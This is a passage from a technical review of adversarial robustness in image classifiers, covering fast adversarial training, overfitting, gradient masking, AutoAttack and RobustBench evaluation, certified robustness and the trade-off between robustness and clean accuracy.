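The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 46.06%. Wong and colleagues concluded that their method is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but in Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training with the same speed-ups is 4.6 points better.

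The new attack also accounts for only a small part of the gain in speed, most of which came from the learning-rate schedule, the arithmetic and the smaller network. FGSM with a random start reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes and seven-step PGD in 17.5, while the original 2017 code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware to train its larger network. An epoch took 13 seconds with "free" training, 25 with FGSM and 105 with PGD, close to the ratio of 1 to 2 to 8 expected from the number of passes.

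Because FGSM training had misled people before, Wong and colleagues also checked some results with an exact solver, which can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a small network's prediction. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, it proved this for 96.8% of test digits after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver was too slow for larger budgets or for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, FGSM training with a random start took 12 hours and reached 43.43% robust accuracy. "Free" training took 52 hours and reached 43.28%, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

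### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training usually fails suddenly. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run without a random start, the network became steadily more robust for about 22 epochs. Then its accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Wong and colleagues, who named this catastrophic overfitting, saw it happen over a couple of epochs. An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 has 391 weight updates, so the collapse takes at most several hundred updates.

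Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the failure was not caused by a lack of variety in the training examples, as Wong and colleagues had proposed. Without a random start, FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran ten-step PGD and then rounded each pixel's change to the nearer of +ε and −ε. The resulting training examples had no more variety than FGSM's, but the network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD.

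They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. If a value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves by α and then returns to the limit if necessary, the root-mean-square size of its change is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this comes to about 7.1/255. FGSM relies on a linear approximation whose error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a shorter change makes the attack more accurate. If this is right, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should work equally well. It gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255. (The researchers stopped all three runs before any collapse.)

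To follow the collapse itself, they measured how linear the loss is around each image:

E[cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and η is random noise within the budget. This gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the perturbation set, and close to 0 if gradients at different points are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After that, FGSM was following a gradient that gave almost no information about the rest of the perturbation set.

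The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough for the researchers to see what had changed. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the problem to individual filters in deeper networks.

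A new network isn't in this state. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the alignment is at least 0.5 for wide one-layer networks with random weights, and an untrained ResNet-18 had 0.85. FGSM is therefore a reasonable attack at the start of training, which explains why the first epochs go well. The measurements show that linearity and robustness disappear together. The single-filter experiment adds evidence about the cause, because removing the source of the nonlinearity restored most of the alignment, though only in a tiny network.

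### Preventing the collapse

A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255. "Free" training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger budgets.

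The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch after each epoch and ended training when accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. With this check, FGSM without a random start reached 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended so early. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps training instead. When a collapse begins, it switches to PGD examples for a few batches until the network recovers, then returns to FGSM. The network collapsed and recovered several times and was still robust at the end.

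Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the gradient alignment. This prevented collapse even at a budget of 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Because the penalty depends on the gradient, the program has to differentiate the gradient itself, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Plain FGSM already takes twice as long as standard training, so GradAlign takes about six times as long. Seven-step PGD takes eight times as long, so GradAlign loses much of the speed advantage that was the reason for using FGSM.

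Later methods try to limit computation by changing the starting point or the step. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several, including one that learns the starting perturbation, one that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, and N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and omits the projection. The protection needed against collapse also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They ran each only once, so this may be chance.

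### Robust overfitting

PGD training with enough steps avoids the sudden collapse, but the network can still gradually lose robustness on new images. In standard training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so developers can train for as long as they like. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even as the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

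Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

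The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published model, and the final accuracy varied by about nine points between epochs.

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting need different checks. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against PGD even on its training images, so a stronger attack on those images will reveal the problem. In robust overfitting, the network withstands the training attack on its training images but fails against the same attack on new ones, so only images kept out of training can reveal the problem. Robust overfitting can occur without catastrophic overfitting, as Rice and colleagues saw with FGSM training after shortening the step to 7/255.

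The cause of the decline in robustness is less clear. Rice and colleagues first suspected the sudden cut in the learning rate, but gentler schedules only made the decline smoother and lowered the peak. Excess network size didn't explain it either, since wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, though their robustness still fell between the two.

### How much the remedies recover

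Early stopping means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test images can inflate the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues chose it on 1,000 images held out from the training set. On a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the epoch was chosen on the test set.

Common methods for reducing overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out part of each image), 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images) and 44.8% with weight decay. Combining these methods with early stopping added little. Training on extra unlabelled images helped more, raising the best result to 59.8%.

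Early stopping also changed how researchers judged newer methods. TRADES, which adds a term to the loss to balance clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large advance. Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training early on the same network design and got 57.7% against the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, so much of its apparent advantage had come from stopping early. On RobustBench, their early-stopped network has 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 9.4 points more than the 2017 model, though it is also twice as wide.

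Two other remedies change how training uses the weights. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights over many updates and uses it as the finished network, which smooths out late changes that fit only the training images. Of two RobustBench entries with the same design, the one with averaging has 62.54% robust accuracy and the one without has 61.56%. Adversarial weight perturbation applies the min-max idea to the weights as well. Before each update, the program shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original weights. This favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly. The method has 56.17% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for TRADES on the same design. The leaderboard doesn't control for other training settings, so these differences are only rough estimates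 of each remedy's effect.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

The basic procedure has changed little since 2017. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still uses PGD training and TRADES as baselines, along with MART, a version that gives more weight to misclassified images. For the baseline, they train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255. The networks at the top of RobustBench are much larger, and their developers added at least 50 million synthetic images to the training data.

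Developers who already have a good standard model can fine-tune it adversarially instead of starting from random weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, did this with ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights that had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained it on perturbed CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, again with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They compared three ways of doing so:

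- Full fine-tuning updates all the weights.
- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, which saves memory.
- Sparse fine-tuning first spends an epoch measuring which weights have the largest gradients on adversarial examples. It then updates only the top 5% of the weights in the main layers.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Hours on one GPU |
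|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.26% | 0.00% | – | – |
| Full | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 |
| LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 |
| Sparse | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 |

None of the methods reduces the computation the attack needs, because the program still has to run every forward and backward pass. Sparse fine-tuning saves about 15% of the memory but almost no time. LoRA is slower than full fine-tuning, probably because its extra matrices add computation to every attack step.

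Accuracy under 20-step PGD depended heavily on which weights were updated. It was 11.92% with a random 5% of the weights and 25.36% with the 5% that had the largest gradients on clean images, compared with 44.41% for the adversarial selection. The advantage over full fine-tuning is less certain. On two other transformers, sparse fine-tuning was 2.1 and 2.7 points behind full fine-tuning under AutoAttack, and about five points behind in clean accuracy. Sparse updates therefore seem to save memory with a modest loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they reached 14.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 4.89% for LoRA and 14.92% for full fine-tuning.

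Fine-tuning made ViT-B robust in under five hours on a single consumer GPU, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 41%, below the 44.04% of the network from 2017. Another vision transformer, XCiT-L12, does much better, with 57.58% on RobustBench.

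## How is robustness measured, and when can the number be trusted?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed on images where earlier ones failed. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known efficient method always works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack gets past the defence, because an attacker needs only one that does.

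Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images. The average accuracy under attack is 60%, but if the two sets of images don't overlap, the classifier withstands both attacks on only 20 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%.

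### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow a gradient, so a model can pass a test just by masking its gradient, as defensive distillation did. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

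They found three causes of masking and a way around each:

- Some defences include an operation without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A compressed image looks much like the original, so the attacker can simply compute the gradient as if the compression did nothing.
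- Some defences make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount, so the gradient from one run may not help against the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This reduced one ImageNet defence from 32.8% accuracy to 0.0%, although its developers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.
- Some defences pass the image through a long loop before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through the loop. The attacker avoids this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

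Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds six of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the code's derivative with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. Its developers designed their own attack on the codes, trained a CIFAR-10 network against it, and reported 80% robust accuracy at a budget of about 8/255.

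Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with the developers' attack. They then used BPDA, replacing each sudden jump in the encoding with a gradual ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% in the same comparison, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained only against a weak attack. The developers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was weak, because noise computed on a different network had reduced accuracy further, to 67%, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

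### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of a particular defence. Almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, though most had already faced an adaptive attack. The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

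k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the class scores jump around. The developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps.

The researchers first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot showed that the scores around an image stayed nearly constant over tiny distances and then jumped, so the gradient PGD followed described only the small plateau around the current point. The researchers therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%.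 As with thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training worse.

Another of the 13 defences tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the class scores changed in an unusual way. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. PGD tends to produce errors with abnormally high confidence, which made them easy to detect. The new attack instead matched the class scores of an ordinary image from another class and checked that they remained stable when noise was added. It fooled the classifier every time without being detected.

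Gradient masking can also be accidental. One defence ended with the operation log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing the operation was enough to break the defence.

### Why adversarial training survived

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for PGD training. Adversarial training adds no random step or unusual operation to the network, so gradient attacks work as intended and succeed on many images. On a model that masks its gradients, these attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks that usually reveal masking.

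PGD training also depends on useful gradients. The network becomes robust by training on perturbations that raise its loss. If its gradients stopped leading to such perturbations, it would no longer train on hard examples, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Adversarial training can therefore cause gradient masking too if the training attack is too weak.

Later tests have supported this conclusion. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the most robust CIFAR-10 networks relied on variants of adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes the method's limits in scale and accuracy.

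### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without choosing any settings. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still gets right:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps and adjusts their size automatically. It catches defences that look robust only because the developer chose a bad step size. It was also the strongest single attack in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomized models.
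2. Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss catches models whose class scores are so large that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes.
3. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change that produces an error and succeeds if this change fits within the budget. It uses the gradients of the class scores, which can remain useful when those of the loss do not.
4. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it can succeed where masking defeats the other three.

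The DLR loss is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are those two scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so a developer cannot weaken the attack by rescaling the scores. AutoAttack uses a similar version that aims at one wrong class at a time, trying up to nine. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class.

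The attacks can give very different results on the same model. Croce and Hein tested these four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. All figures are percent accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Developers' figure | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with early stopping | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Substitute for cross-entropy in training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
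| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-WTA | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

An evaluator who attacked the second network using only the cross-entropy loss would have measured a robust accuracy of 89.48%, when the true figure is zero. Against k-WTA, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack found the most. Against bilateral adversarial training, the four attacks together lowered accuracy almost two points further than FAB alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and for 13 of them it was more than ten points lower.

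### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench makes results comparable by fixing the dataset and budget for each leaderboard. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the input are not zero in general.
- They always give the same output for the same image.
- They do not run an optimization loop while classifying.

These rules exclude the main sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Some excluded defences may work, and randomness can help to prove robustness, but no standard test can reliably evaluate the excluded defences. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since they would rather leave out a good defence than list an inflated number.

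Developers submit their model with a public paper, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. Anyone can then report a stronger attack, and the "best known" column shows the model's accuracy under that attack if it is lower than under AutoAttack.

The gap between the two results is largest for models with unusual components. The k-WTA entry, a different network from the one that fell to 0.16%, drops from 18.50% to 7.40% when the evaluator restarts Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. Developers add the MeanSparse operator to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal features. It appears to improve the top network on the leaderboard from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adapted version of Auto-PGD that uses BPDA lowers the score to 73.10%, about 0.6 points below the score without MeanSparse. Another network scores 71.07% without MeanSparse. With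 it, the network scores 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the adapted attack.

A stronger attack makes much less difference to ordinary adversarially trained networks. For eleven such entries, the developers added another PGD-based attack that targets each wrong class, and the best-known accuracy is at most 0.13 points below the accuracy under AutoAttack. For most other entries the two accuracies are the same, but perhaps only because nobody has reported a stronger attack.

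### Warning signs

An evaluator can look for signs that an attack isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single gradient step causes more errors than many small steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.
- Accuracy does not reach zero when the budget is unlimited.

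One of the 13 defences from 2020, a classifier based on generative models, showed the last sign. Attacks on its MNIST version failed to reduce accuracy to zero even at a budget of 0.5, enough to turn every image grey. The classifier was also randomised and misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

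AutoAttack checks for one of these signs automatically. It warns if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three white-box attacks. RobustBench marks the k-WTA entry as potentially unreliable for this reason, but does not mark either MeanSparse entry. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test. A defence can show none of them and still rely on masking, particularly if it adds random noise inside the network.

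Noise computed on another model is also a weak test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

Evaluators can also record how the loss changes during an attack. If it is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps, and if it jumps around, as it did for k-WTA, the gradients are probably misleading. Durgule tracked the loss during 20-step PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST to test whether these curves also show how robust a network is. Two networks, adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that networks with similar curves can differ greatly in robustness.

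The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. Those accuracies are for attacks at a budget of 0.2, but the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%. Similar curves therefore went with similar robustness. A more useful result is that the gradient direction changed little after the first step in one network (a cosine similarity of 0.76) but a lot in the other (0.20), so a stable direction isn't necessary for high accuracy under PGD. But Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so gradient masking could explain some of the second network's apparent robustness.

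### Can AI agents evaluate defences?

The 2020 study argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents that read and write code could do it. It used two kinds of defence, the original code from research projects and simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images so that the defence misclassifies them. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the original defences.

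In an earlier round of tests, Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy. The best agent got 31 of the 51 original defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11 with PGD. It never found the right way to work around masked gradients. It also failed on all 16 defences that used an outdated version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because it kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

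The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so these success rates probably understate what agents can do now. When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the altered images and checking that the changes stay within the perturbation budget. A failed attack doesn't show that a defence is robust, whether the attacker is an agent or a human.

### Proving that no attack can succeed

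A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation can change a classifier's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the classifier may also be robust on images for which the verifier finds no proof.

Interval bounds are one way to compute a certificate. Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.3 and the budget is 0.1. The first pixel can then lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and the second anywhere in [0.2, 0.4]. The output of a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The verifier passes such intervals through every layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no attack within the budget can succeed.

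The intervals are often too wide because the verifier treats values as independent when they are not. Suppose two units both output x₁, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4], or [−0.2, 0.2]. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so developers usually have to train a network specifically to keep the intervals narrow.

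Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common label. If the attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the noisy copies move with it, but their distribution still overlaps heavily with the original one. If a label had probability p before the move, it has at least

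Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

afterwards, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no change shorter than that can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 93.3%, the guaranteed distance is 0.75. Because the program estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it applies to the majority vote, not to the original network.

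A network's certified and empirical accuracy can be very close. In 2020, an MNIST network trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. It was also the most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested. The same training method did much worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where RobustBench lists a network with 32.24% certified accuracy, 32.64% under AutoAttack and only 44.73% on clean images. The leaderboard's top network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, far higher than the certified network's accuracy on clean images.

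Smoothing does not close this gap either. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.75, and 12.5% for changes of up to 2.0. Changing every pixel value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, so the 12.5% also holds for that budget. The comparison is rough because the method targets ℓ2 changes, and a radius of 2.0 includes many changes that the ℓ∞ budget doesn't allow.

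According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from methods that limit how fast a network's output can change with its input. Work on certified training now often reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which bound the same network's robustness from below and above. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified and AutoAttack accuracy for networks with only seven layers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the certified accuracy that a slower, exact verifier could prove.

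A network with low certified accuracy may still be robust. Croce and colleagues find that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained to be certified, and that attacks usually give the tighter bound. They therefore rank networks by accuracy under attack.

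## How is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy assessed, and how large is it?

Most papers on a new defence report clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at a single perturbation budget, and compare both with those of earlier robust networks. Few also give the clean accuracy of a comparable network with standard training, which is needed to measure the trade-off. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, a robust network's clean accuracy is about 8 to 11 percentage points lower than that of a standard network with the same design and training data. On CIFAR-100 the gap is almost twice as large.

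### The usual assessment

In *Robust Alignment*, a typical recent example, Wang and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training that uses weaker perturbations on images close to a class boundary. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. The main tables include more than a dozen other robust methods but no network with standard training, so they don't show how much clean accuracy the new method loses relative to standard training.

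Wang and colleagues also combine the two accuracies, a and b, into a single score, using either their mean or their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Methods can rank differently on the two scores. On CIFAR-100, MMA has 60.60% clean and 18.40% robust accuracy, while SOVR has 52.10% and 24.30%. MMA has the higher mean (39.5 versus 38.2), but SOVR has the higher harmonic mean (33.1 versus 28.2).

A network with no defence can even have a higher mean than a robust one. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) used standard training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. It classified 75.42% of clean images correctly and 0.01% under PGD, so its mean is 37.7. This is higher than the 35.9 of GAIRAT, another robust method in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The harmonic mean avoids this problem because it is close to zero whenever either accuracy is. But it still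 sets a fixed balance between the two, and a developer who expects few attacks may want a different one.

### Training the same network twice

The most direct way to measure the trade-off is to train the same network design twice, once on clean images and once on perturbed ones. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017, as did Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) when they introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Hou and Liu did it for two designs. All the figures below are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the robust networks were trained with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

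| Network and robust training method | Standard training | Robust training | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, PGD (2017) | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD (2019) | 95.29% | 85.49% | 9.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (2019) | 95.29% | 84.92% | 10.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD (2026) | 95.37% | 86.40% | 9.0 |
| ResNet-18, PGD (2026) | 95.09% | 84.07% | 11.0 |

On CIFAR-100, Hou and Liu's two designs lost 18.1 and 19.8 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with standard training misclassified about one clean image in 20, while the robust one misclassified about one in six.

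### A curve over training budgets

These costs apply to one budget, and a developer could choose a smaller one. Hou and Liu trained each network at five budgets and tested it at all five. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include the following:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.09% | 2.21% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 71.31% | 7.12% |
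| 2/255 | 91.11% | 75.03% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 74.22% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 68.10% | 31.29% |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy at 2/255 from 2% to 71%. Training at the usual budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another nine points and leaves the network slightly less robust at 2/255 than training at 1/255 does. A developer who expects only small perturbations therefore does worse on both measures by training at 8/255.

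The robust accuracies in this table are low for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues measured 46.74% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with PGD training at 8/255, 15 points higher than Hou and Liu's result. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, apparently without early stopping, so robust overfitting may explain part of the difference. The two networks' clean accuracies differ by only about a point, so the table is a better guide to how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy than to how much it raises robust accuracy.

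Hou and Liu propose a single network that takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and rescales its internal features to match. They report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary PGD training. But their two figures come from different settings, because the evaluator tells the network to expect no attack for the first and an attack of 8/255 for the second. Hou and Liu acknowledge that users would rarely know which setting to choose in practice. With the expected budget fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%, so most of the gain in clean accuracy disappears.

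The remaining advantage may disappear under a stronger attack. The network scored 25.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, six points below ordinary PGD training, although Hou and Liu write that it matches or beats the best baseline at every perturbation budget under all three of their attacks.

### Two kinds of robust error

Zhang and colleagues split a network's robust error, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy, into two parts. The network misclassifies some of these images even without an attack. Their share is the natural error. The network classifies the others correctly until the attacker changes them, which means that they lie within the budget of a boundary between classes. Their share is the boundary error. No image can belong to both groups, so

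robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error is therefore the clean accuracy minus the robust accuracy, and anyone can compute it from a leaderboard. These are four CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, with all figures in percent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
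| Standard training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 5.22 | 94.78 | 100.00 |
| PGD training (2017) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 12.86 | 43.10 | 55.96 |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92 | 53.08 | 15.08 | 31.84 | 46.92 |
| Leading network | 93.68 | 73.71 | 6.32 | 19.97 | 26.29 |

The first three rows show a trade-off. PGD training removed more than half of the boundary error but added 7.6 points of natural error, and TRADES reduced boundary error further while adding more natural error. The leading network has less of both kinds of error than the 2017 network. Its robust error is 29.7 points lower, and 23.1 of those points come from boundary error. Its boundary error is still three times its natural error, so most of its failures under attack are on images it would classify correctly without the attack.

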